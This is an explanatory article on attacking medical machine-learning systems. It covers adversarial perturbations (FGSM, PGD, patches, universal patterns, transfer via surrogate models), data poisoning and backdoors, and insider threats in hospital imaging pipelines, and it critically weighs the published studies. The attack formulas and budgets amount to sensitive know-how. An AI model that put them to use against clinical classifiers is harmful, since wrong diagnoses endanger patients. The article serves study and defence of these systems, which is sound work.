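# Adversarial attacks, data poisoning and federated learning in medical machine learning

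## Clinical models and the points where they can be attacked

Medical machine learning uses computer models that learn from past cases to interpret scans, heart tracings and patient records. A model might flag a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray or grade diabetic damage to a retina. Developers collect thousands of examples labelled with the right answers, rather than writing out rules for the model to follow. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels.

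Software built in this way has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can make a trained model give a wrong output by altering an image, usually too slightly for a radiologist to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. Models can leak patient data too. Hospitals are interested in federated learning mainly for privacy. Each hospital computes updates on its own data and a server combines them into one model, so patient records stay at the hospital. But the updates can still leak data, and a participating hospital can corrupt the model for all the others.

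Researchers have demonstrated these attacks in laboratories. Whether anyone would carry one out against a working clinical system depends on how images move through the hospital and who would gain from an incorrect output.

### The path of one X-ray

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, a radiographer may take a chest X-ray. The machine saves it as a file in the DICOM format (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard that hospital imaging equipment shares. The file contains the pixels and a header with the patient's name, the date and the machine's settings. It travels over the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where radiologists call up images. Transfer software sends a copy to the model, which may run in the hospital or on a vendor's servers, and resizes the image to suit the model. The model returns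 a score, such as 0.93 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). A high score may move the image up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist's report enters the patient's electronic record, which billing staff use to choose the codes they send to the insurer.

An attacker could alter an image at any step before the model reads it, including during capture. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical ophthalmologist who sticks a specially computed patch on the lens of a retinal camera, which alters every photograph without any file being edited. After capture, anyone who can write to the folder where images wait for the model could modify them there, and the radiologist would still see the unaltered originals from the archive. Once the model has run, an attacker could change the result without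 using machine learning, by editing the score or the report.

Medical imaging infrastructure is poorly protected. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) notes that DICOM predates concerns about cybersecurity, and cites a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. That figure is now old, and it covers images that outsiders could read and copy, whereas changing an image on its way to a model requires more than read access.

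The same X-ray may be used months later to train a model. Staff export a few years of images from the archive, remove the names and label each image, often with software that reads the old reports. Developers set some patients aside for testing and train on the rest, usually starting from a network that someone else has trained on everyday photographs. If the model does well on the test patients, the hospital installs it and may later retrain it on newer images. The points of attack are different here. An attacker could insert doctored images into the export, change labels or tamper with the starting network. An attacker could also copy the export or try to recover patient data from the finished model. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, count every hospital, clinic, laboratory and home monitor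 that contributes to a training set as a place where bad data could enter, and large projects have hundreds of them.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input, here an image, and returns a score for each possible label. For a single finding, the score is a number between 0 and 1. The vendor or the hospital sets a threshold, and the software flags any image that scores above it. The model computes the score from the pixels through a long series of arithmetic operations. The coefficients in these operations are the model's parameters, and there are commonly many millions of them.

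Training sets those parameters. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's score fits the label of an example. For a diseased image a common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the score for disease: a score of 0.9 costs 0.105, and a score of 0.1 costs 2.303. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the total loss over the training set small,

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

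where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta$ the model. The tool for this search is the gradient, which lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes another batch of images, and does this over and over.

An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels while keeping the parameters fixed. The gradient then shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. A tiny change to every pixel can be enough to move the score across the threshold.

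Studies of these attacks mostly report accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly, and it can make a model for a rare condition look better than it is. If 20 films in 1,000 show a pneumothorax, a program that always answers "no" is 98% accurate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Suppose two diseased films score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy films score 0.6 and 0.1. The diseased film has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Some attack studies report an AUROC of 0, which means that the attack made every diseased image score below every healthy one.

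### Goals and access

Attackers may want to cause a wrong output, corrupt the model or steal data. To cause a wrong output, they alter the model's input and leave the model unchanged. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) distinguishes targeted attacks, which push an image into a class the attacker has chosen, from untargeted attacks, which push it into any incorrect class. When there are only two classes, such as cataract and healthy, the two kinds of attack are the same.

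An attacker corrupts the model by poisoning its training data. This may damage the model generally, or it may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored model can pass its tests because the test images do not contain the trigger.

Attackers can steal data through an ordinary breach of the archive, which requires no knowledge of models. But data can also leak from the model itself. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* explains that language models, for example, can memorise sensitive passages of their training data and reproduce them.

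The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Black-box attackers with no contact with the target train a surrogate model and craft adversarial examples on it, hoping these will also fool the target. Bortsova and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most realistic kind for medical imaging. That seems right for outsiders, since vendors do not usually share their parameters, though a developer who builds on a public model reveals a good deal about the resulting model.

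An insider is someone whose job already gives them access to the images, labels or software. Insiders can differ in what they know about the model and which data they can reach. A technician may know nothing about a model's parameters but still be able to put files in the archive, while an engineer at the vendor may have the parameters but never see a patient's scan.

### The argument that medicine is unusually exposed

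In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues successfully attacked three medical image classifiers, but much of the paper is about American health care and who in it would profit from a wrong answer. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) is a shorter version published in *Science*.

The preprint by Finlayson and colleagues begins with the money at stake in health care. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate cited in the preprint put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Much of this fraud is upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. Insurers respond by asking for proof of the diagnosis, and Finlayson and colleagues consider it almost inevitable that insurers will eventually want an algorithm to confirm it. Their example comes from dermatology,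 where a Florida doctor had received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a melanoma classifier to approve each excision, a dishonest dermatologist could add adversarial noise to the photographs and continue performing unnecessary excisions.

An attacker could gain more from a drug trial. According to one study cited in the preprint, the median cancer drug had brought in $1.67 billion four years after approval. Researchers often judge a cancer drug partly by how much tumour remains on a scan. If regulators let a model measure the tumour, a company could tamper with the scans taken after treatment. Insurers could also benefit from an attack. If they had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model detected diabetic retinopathy, they could save money by altering mildly positive images so that the model classified them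 as negative.

Clinical models are also vulnerable for technical reasons. Radiologists disagree about many images, so a reviewer has little reason to object if an attacker alters only borderline cases. Medical images are highly standardised, with chest films taken at a fixed position and exposure, so an attack does not have to work from many angles and in all weathers, as an altered road sign must to fool a car's camera. Developers tend to fine-tune the same few pretrained networks, which makes it easier for an attacker to build a surrogate model. Hospitals are also slow to update their software. In 2013 most American hospitals still coded diagnoses with a scheme published in 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990.

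Of these reasons, the one about borderline cases is the most specific to medicine and probably the hardest to fix through engineering, because no better label exists to check against. The coding example is weaker because hospitals and insurers have to change a national coding scheme together, whereas a vendor can replace a model on its own servers without waiting for anyone.

A fraudster could submit a picture of somebody else's melanoma instead of making an adversarial example, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with earlier ones of the same patient, or search its files for the same picture under another name. An adversarial example passes both checks because it is an image of the right patient. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues describe an escalation in which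 fraudsters would try substitution first and turn to imperceptible noise once insurers had started checking identities. Fraudsters would therefore have a motive for a true adversarial attack only after insurers had blocked substitution. A newer shortcut is to generate the X-ray with AI, which a search for duplicates would not catch because there is no original. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* quotes a researcher who worries about invented fractures in lawsuits.

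### Does the incentive exist yet?

All of these frauds require a payer or regulator to rely on a model's reading of an image supplied by the interested party. That was a forecast in 2018, and part of it has come true. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports on a pilot that uses AI in coverage decisions for Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65. An 83-year-old man in Seattle with a spinal condition was refused a steroid injection three times and learned at the third refusal that the decision had come from AI. The pilot puts an algorithm between doctor and payment, much as was forecast in the preprint, but it is still some way from an insurer running a classifier over submitted scans and paying according to the score.

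The other difficulty is that easier frauds exist, such as upcoding, which takes no technical skill. Finlayson and colleagues note that some doctors overstate anaesthesia times. Other adjustments use only truthful codes. The Endocrine Society's website, for example, advised doctors not to use the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity and to bill for its component diseases instead, because insurers tend to refuse the combination of metabolic syndrome and obesity. Someone who can raise revenue this way has little reason to add adversarial noise to an image. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson said that doctors and hospitals already game the billing system. He also dismissed the idea of a murderer tampering with cancer diagnoses, saying there are far more effective ways to kill someone.

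Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to how the *Science* article frames the problem. People who work with automated systems routinely adjust what they enter so that the system reaches the right decision. A doctor who is sure that a patient needs a treatment, and rewords the record until the software approves it, is doing what an attacker does. Where nobody can establish the true diagnosis, no test on the input can tell the two apart. In Slee's view, treating doctors as the likely attackers means taking the insurer's side in a dispute about money. This criticism is a little harsh, since the preprint includes an insurer who tampers with retinal images, and the *Science* article has a doctor who games an opioid algorithm for a patient in real need. But the difficulty he raises is practical, because any control strict enough to stop the fraud also stops the honest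 correction.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original. Health care fraud is common and well documented, and the technical vulnerabilities are real, but the case for this particular fraud remains incomplete until image classifiers decide payments or approvals.

### Insiders

Abtahi and colleagues consider data poisoning by staff with motives other than fraud. They list radiology technicians, pathology staff, those who document care in the electronic record, clinical data analysts and research coordinators as possible attackers, all of whom add to or handle training data as part of their work. They assume the attacker knows roughly what type of model the hospital uses but cannot see its code or access the training servers or the deployed system. The attacker's aim could be personal gain, sabotage of a rival institution or harm to a particular group of patients.

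They build eight scenarios from this. In one, an insider with access to the PACS adds about 250 doctored images to a training set of a million, and a pneumonia model begins to miss the disease in certain groups of patients. Others concern organ allocation, or hundreds of recruits who book appointments and recite scripted symptoms to get false histories into the records.

Abtahi and colleagues state that the scenarios are projections, not documented incidents. They rate their confidence as "medium" for five of the eight scenarios and "low" for the other three. None is rated "high", which they reserve for scenarios with direct support from studies relevant to health care. Their estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed, often six to twelve months and sometimes years, come from expert judgement. The list of roles is more reliable than the scenarios because it is based on what these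 employees can already do in their normal work.

### Looking for real cases

When the *Science* article appeared, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute to which two of them belonged, said much the same about adversarial examples in general.

A small search in October 2026 found only one claim of an attack on a deployed clinical model. The search consisted of one web query and one news query, and did not cover the incident databases. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an intruder at an unnamed NHS trust in the East of England who, over about six weeks, added a faint pattern to 340 to 400 chest X-rays on their way from the archive to a screening model. The pattern was meant to make diseased films score as healthy. The report dates confirmation of the attack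 to May 2026 and adds that a radiologist had reviewed every case the system flagged.

The account names neither the vendor nor a source, and the news query found no other report of the event. The details also seem inconsistent, since the pattern supposedly produced confident negatives, but the vendor reportedly noticed the attack because scores had drifted towards the middle of the range. An incident of this size, with three official bodies notified, should have left some other public record. Unless the trust or a regulator confirms the attack, it does not count as documented.

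The search found no confirmed attack on a model in clinical use, through either altered inputs or poisoned training data. It was too small to rule out such attacks, and some would be easy to miss because a radiologist can't report a change too faint to see, and a poisoned model's errors could be mistaken for ordinary bias. Weaknesses in deployed products are easier to document. *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes a serious one that the firm's own researchers found in an unnamed AI tool for writing clinical notes, but it doesn't describe any criminal use of that weakness.

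## How small changes to an image reverse a diagnosis

The gradient with respect to the pixels gives an attacker a direction for every pixel, brighter or darker, but leaves open how far to go. Large changes would fool any model and would also spoil the picture for a human viewer. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε, and look for the most damage an attacker can do within it. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the attacker's problem as

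$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model and ℓ the loss, as in training. The perturbation δ is a list with one number for each pixel, which the attacker adds to the image. The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest number in that list, ignoring signs, so the condition under "max" means that no pixel may move by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the file stores 256 grey levels, ε = 1/255 lets each pixel move one level up or down.### One step or many

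The quickest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε, whether its gradient is large or tiny. The attacker can ignore the gradient's size because the budget applies to each pixel separately, and moving one pixel less would not let the attacker move another one further.

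FGSM needs only one gradient calculation. Its weakness is that it measures the gradient at the original image and then assumes that the same directions hold all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes as the multi-step form of FGSM, recalculates the gradient as it goes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

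The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the image within the budget by moving any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 1/255 (about 0.0039), a pixel that started at 0.5000 and has reached 0.5042 goes back to 0.5039. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) start from a random point inside the budget and take 20 steps of ε/10. These steps add up to 2ε, which is enough to move a pixel from its lower limit to its upper limit.

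### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest model that can fail in this way is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the input is a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. The model turns the total score $s$ into a probability of disease with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. An attacker wants to raise the score of a healthy patient's image from −3.89, which corresponds to a 2% probability of disease.

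With ε = 1/255, the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by one grey level and darkens all the others by one. Each change adds only 0.02/255, or about 0.00008, to the score. But all 50,176 changes push in the same direction:

$$50{,}176 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 3.94$$

The score rises from −3.89 to just above zero, and the probability from 2% to about 50%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is the square root of the number of pixels times the size of one contribution, 224 × 0.02/255, or about 0.02, so the probability stays at 2%. A model can therefore perform well on grainy images and still fail on an adversarial pattern that changes each pixel no more than the grain does.

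*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a general formula for linear classifiers. Changing each pixel by twice the absolute score, divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, exactly reverses the score. Half that change is enough to reach the 50% line. In the example, this is 3.89/1,003.5, just under one grey level. Large images are more vulnerable because each extra pixel adds to the denominator. If the weights stay the same size, an image with twice as many pixels needs only half the change per pixel to shift the score by the same amount.

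The layers of a deep network mostly consist of weighted sums followed by simple operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Although the network as a whole is not linear, close to any one image its score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the linear attack with the gradient in place of fixed weights.

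The network's score is only roughly linear within the budget. If it were exactly linear, FGSM would already do all the damage possible and PGD would add nothing. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ma and colleagues, with ε = 1/255, FGSM reduced the model's accuracy to 30.0% and PGD reduced it to 0.4%, so the score evidently curves a good deal even within that narrow range.

Dong and colleagues summarise another explanation, from Ilyas and others, who argue that images contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people do not use or notice. Training rewards a network for using any such pattern, and an attacker can then change the pattern without altering anything a doctor would look at. This is compatible with the linear account, which explains how small changes accumulate but not why the network gives weight to those patterns.

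### Three clinical classifiers

For their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. One checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy that needs referral, another checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, and the third checks close-up photographs of the skin for melanoma. To make each one, the researchers took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on public medical images. For the white-box attack, they ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets, and includes the patch attacks described below.

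| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| White-box PGD | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Patch from a natural image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| White-box adversarial patch | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |

After the PGD attack, all three models misclassified every test image. Their average confidence in those wrong answers was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on the unaltered images. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught none of these errors.

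These conditions strongly favor the attacker, who has the model's parameters, the finished digital image and the correct label, and can write the altered file back before the model receives it. The parameters are sometimes easy to get. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked three existing networks, for melanoma, diabetic retinopathy and 14 chest diseases, and found all of them vulnerable. Trained parameters for the melanoma and chest networks were available online, as is common for research models. Commercial products are usually less open.

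### Patches

PGD computes a new perturbation for each image. An adversarial patch is a small picture that the attacker computes once and can then paste onto any image. The patch is plainly visible, and the budget ε doesn't apply to it, because the attacker limits the area of the change instead of its strength. Finlayson and colleagues looked for the patch $\hat p$ that solves

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \Pr\big(\hat y \mid A(p, X, L, T)\big)\big]$$

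The function $A$ pastes patch $p$ onto image $X$ at location $L$, after rotating and scaling it by $T$. The attacker wants the label $\hat y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many images, locations and transformations, so the search favours a patch that works almost anywhere. An attack using a patch on a camera lens is therefore conceivable, although the researchers pasted theirs in digitally.

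A large patch also hides part of the image, which alone could confuse a model. As a control, Finlayson and colleagues took the ordinary medical image to which the model gave the highest probability for the target class, shrank it to the size of the adversarial patch and pasted it in. Accuracy fell to 78.5% on retinal images and 67.5% on skin images, compared with nearly zero under the adversarial patch.

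The control did more harm than the accuracy figures suggest. On chest X-rays, pasting in a shrunken film lowered accuracy only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but it cut AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539, so the model ranked diseased films above healthy ones little better than chance. Reversing the answers still took an optimised patch, but someone who only wanted to make the X-ray model useless would not have needed one.

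### Are medical images easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues used the same three tasks with much smaller budgets, and added chest X-ray models that choose among three or four findings. They raised ε from 0.2/255 to 5/255 and ran four white-box attacks: FGSM, PGD, the similar basic iterative method, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which reduces the correct class's lead over the others. At 1/255, each of the three multi-step attacks brought accuracy below 0.5% on every dataset. On two-class chest X-rays, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.6% at 0.3/255.

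An 8-bit image file stores only whole grey levels, so it cannot hold a change of 0.3 of a level. An attacker would have to add the change after the software converts the image to decimal numbers. The researchers also scaled their pixel values to run from −1 to 1. If they measured ε on that scale, their value of 1/255 equals half a grey level.

Ma and colleagues conclude from these results that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, and they offer two explanations. One is the complex texture of some medical images. Maps of the pixels that most affect the loss showed larger areas in some medical images than in photographs, which gives an attacker more pixels where a small change has a large effect. They admit that texture is only a partial explanation, because some photographs have complex textures too.

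The researchers gave more weight to the size of the networks as an explanation. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and it may be far larger than a yes-or-no question about a retina requires. The researchers found that the network had learned rather simple patterns from medical images. They then shifted individual images in two directions, by up to 8/255 in each, and plotted the loss. The loss rose steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around photographs. A steep loss surface means that a small change can do a lot of damage, but it doesn't show that the size of the network caused the weakness. The researchers used the same ResNet-50 design for all five medical datasets, and a better test would train small and large networks on the same images and attack both.

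A more basic problem is that the comparison with photographs mixes two kinds of attack. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, but the budget they cite for photographs, more than 8/255, is what targeted attacks often need. A targeted attack on photographs must force one chosen answer out of a thousand, which is harder than causing any error and much harder than flipping a yes to a no.

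For that figure, they appear to rely on *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which also includes an untargeted test on photographs. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, which started at two grey levels. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports error rates of 63% to 69% (accuracy of 31% to 37%) for FGSM on photographs at budgets from 2 to 32 levels.

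FGSM at 1/255 reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' retinal model to 1.2%, their chest model to 1.9% and their skin model to 30.0%. The retinal and chest models therefore did worse than the photograph classifiers did under the same attack with a larger perturbation, and the skin model did about as well. The comparison isn't fair, because the networks and the number of classes differ, but it suggests that the gap depends on the dataset and is smaller than "1 against 8".

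On chest X-rays, accuracy under an FGSM attack at 0.3/255 was 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that models with more classes are more vulnerable. If that trend continued, an untargeted attack on a classifier with a thousand classes should be even easier, which would make the apparent resistance of photographs harder to explain.

The chest X-ray result is also weaker than it looks, because the model performed poorly even before the attack. Its accuracy on unaltered films was 94.0%, but its AUROC was only 0.61. A model can get such numbers by labelling nearly every film healthy when few of them show a pneumothorax, so reversing its output isn't the same as reversing a competent reading. Finlayson and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.937 with the same type of network and the same source of images, so a much better model was possible.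 The retinal and skin models performed better, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.79, and the finding that a change of 1/255 can be enough is based mainly on them.

Later papers have repeated the broader claim without these reservations. Xu and colleagues cite it as a finding that medical images are more vulnerable, and Dong and colleagues write that several studies have shown the same. The evidence from Ma and colleagues supports something more modest. Some medical classifiers fail at extremely small budgets, and in the retinal case probably sooner than a photograph classifier would. (The same study found that detectors could pick out the altered images easily.)

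### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Like a patch, it works on many images, so the attacker computes it only once. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) built such patterns by starting from zero and going through the training images in random order. They computed an FGSM step for one image at a time and added it to the pattern, keeping the total within a limit.

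They tested seven network architectures on classifying seven kinds of skin lesion, sorting optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, into four categories, and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. On Inception V3, which earlier medical studies had often used, one fixed pattern changed the label of 90.0% of skin images, 73.9% of OCT scans and 79.8% of chest X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed 11.8%, 3.4% and 3.0%.

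The budget was about 10 grey levels for skin images and chest X-rays and about 15 for OCT, much more than in the experiments at 1/255. Hirano and colleagues call the altered images almost imperceptible and print examples, but radiologists would need to view full-size images on a diagnostic monitor to confirm this.

An untargeted universal pattern caused most of the altered skin images to be classified into a few categories, among them dermatofibroma, a harmless growth that made up about 1% of the test images. A clinic would probably notice a sudden rise in dermatofibroma diagnoses. Targeted patterns, which are more useful to a fraudster, also worked. One made Inception V3 label 94.4% of skin images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% under random noise. Another made it label 96.1% of chest X-rays as normal, although half of those X-rays were already normal.

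The study also offers some evidence on whether the vulnerability comes from using large networks. VGG16 and VGG19, the shallowest networks compared, had fooling rates of only about 50% on chest X-rays, and Hirano and colleagues suggest that shallow networks may be more robust. But half the test films were healthy and half showed pneumonia, so an accurate model that starts giving the same answer for every film changes about half its labels. The VGG networks did roughly this, so their lower fooling rate is not a sign of robustness.

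The targeted attacks on OCT scans do not fit the theory either, because depth alone cannot explain the differences between networks. When the target label was "normal", the pattern succeeded on 32% and 41% of scans with the VGG networks and on 84% to 85% with three of the others. But with DenseNet 121 and DenseNet 169, which have 121 and 169 layers, it succeeded on only about 42%, roughly the same as with VGG19.

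All these patterns came from the medical training images, which an outsider may not have. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, showed that patterns made from everyday photographs also work if the developer started from a network pretrained on photographs, as developers of medical classifiers often do. Keeping patient images confidential therefore does not reliably prevent these attacks.

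### Foundation models for pathology

In much recent pathology research, developers start from a foundation model instead of building a separate network for each task. A foundation model is a large network trained on huge numbers of images, but not for any particular diagnosis. It turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train small classifiers on those features. Most foundation models for pathology are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares, describe each square with a list of numbers and repeatedly update each description using information from all the others.

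Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked the features directly by searching for one fixed pattern that makes the features of an altered image point in as different a direction as possible from those of the original. The search used no diagnoses and no knowledge of the classifier that would later use the features. It used 900 small images of bowel tissue and took about 13 minutes on a single graphics card.

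The pattern, computed on a model called UNI2-h, reduced that model's accuracy in classifying nine tissue types from 97.37% to 12.27%, close to the roughly 11% expected from random guessing. It also reduced the accuracy of the six other foundation models in the study, even though the researchers had not used those models' parameters to compute it. Random noise within the same limit had a negligible effect on all seven models, as expected from the linear example.

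Wang and colleagues also compared the universal pattern with perturbations made for a single image or tissue type. Perturbations made for individual images reduced accuracy to 0% on those images but left it at 95.00% on others. A pattern made for one tissue type reduced accuracy to 1.42% on the images used to make it and 29.80% on new images of that type. The universal pattern was weaker on the images used to make it, reducing accuracy to 14.10%, but worked just as well on new ones. On images of six cancer types from a different collection, however, accuracy fell by only about 20%.

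The changes were limited to 20 grey levels, and the researchers note that a higher limit makes the pattern easier to see. The models recognised tissue types in squares of 224 × 224 pixels, whereas a pathologist makes a diagnosis from a whole slide, which can contain thousands of such squares. Wang and colleagues expect software for whole slides to fail too, because it uses the same features, and they write that even proprietary systems can be compromised. Both claims go beyond the experiments, which used models shared on the website Hugging Face.

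Researchers have also begun to attack medical vision-language models, which take an image and answer in words. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) report that perturbations that carry over between models produced plausible but incorrect diagnoses across six types of imaging. Benchmarks such as *MedFM-Robust* (2026) measure how well medical foundation models handle disturbances typical of medical imaging, but a model could do well on them without being any safer from a perturbation optimised to fool it.

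### Outlines and measurements

Many clinical models perform segmentation: instead of choosing a label for an image, they mark the pixels that belong to an organ or a tumour. Doctors use the resulting outline to measure size or plan treatment. An attacker can target such a model by changing only the loss, so that it measures errors in the outline. Studies usually report the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two do not overlap.

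*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) tests two attacks designed for ultrasound. The first amplifies speckle, the grainy texture in all ultrasound images. It lowered the mean Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, and the resulting outlines both missed parts of nodules and included healthy tissue. Drops on individual clips ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. The second attack, which alters the image's frequencies, lowered the mean score only to 0.65.

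These two attacks also show that ε can be a poor guide to what a viewer would notice. The speckle attack had the larger maximum pixel change, 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the frequency attack. But its images scored higher on structural similarity to the originals, 0.94 compared with 0.82. Structural similarity measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 for identical images.

Some segmentation models take a written description of the object along with the image. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) applies FGSM and PGD to such models, using endoscopy, skin photography and heart ultrasound images. The Dice score fell as the budget for changing each pixel rose. One of the four budgets was 0.5, which is half the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a change that large would be obvious. Only the results near the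 lowest budget, 0.01, are relevant to a hidden attack.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on a network that helps physicists choose the radiation dose for CT scans. The physicists scan a plastic block containing small cylinders, and the network rates how clearly a cylinder is visible on a four-point scale and marks its position. FGSM changed the rating in up to 75% of cases. Attacks on the position succeeded less often, in about 25% of cases with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. A Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest sufficient change, succeeded in close to 50% of cases on both tasks.

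In the successful attacks, most overall statistics of the image stayed stable while certain texture measures shifted consistently. That fits the idea that networks rely on fine patterns that people do not notice. Balli and colleagues used no patient images, and their network does not make diagnoses. But a hospital applies one scan protocol to many patients, so a wrong rating from the network could expose all of them to more radiation than they need, or leave their doctors with images too poor to show a faint lesion.

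## Attacks without access to the model, and forged scans

An attacker who lacks the parameters of a vendor's classifier has to start by training a surrogate model on images such as public retinal photographs with their diagnoses. The attacker then uses PGD to alter an image so that the surrogate misclassifies it, and submits the altered image to the vendor's classifier. If that classifier also misclassifies the image, the attack has transferred.

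### Why an attack carries over

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images that score exactly at its threshold. When two networks learn the same diagnosis, both boundaries must separate roughly the same diseased and healthy images. Bortsova and colleagues cite measurements by Tramèr and others in which the boundaries of different networks were closer, on average, to each other than to the images. A change large enough to move an image across one boundary will therefore often move it across the other.

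The direction of the change matters too. Take again the linear model with 50,176 weights of +0.02 or −0.02, and suppose that the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for a share $q$ of the pixels. Those pixels push the target's score the way the attacker wants and the rest push it back, so the score moves by

$$(2q-1) \times 50{,}176 \times 0.02 \times \epsilon$$

With full agreement, changing each pixel by one grey level raises the probability of disease from 2% to about 50%. With 60% agreement, the same change raises it only to about 4%, and the attacker needs almost five grey levels per pixel to reach 50%. A poor surrogate can therefore still work, but it requires a more visible change. At 50% agreement, the surrogate is no better than chance.

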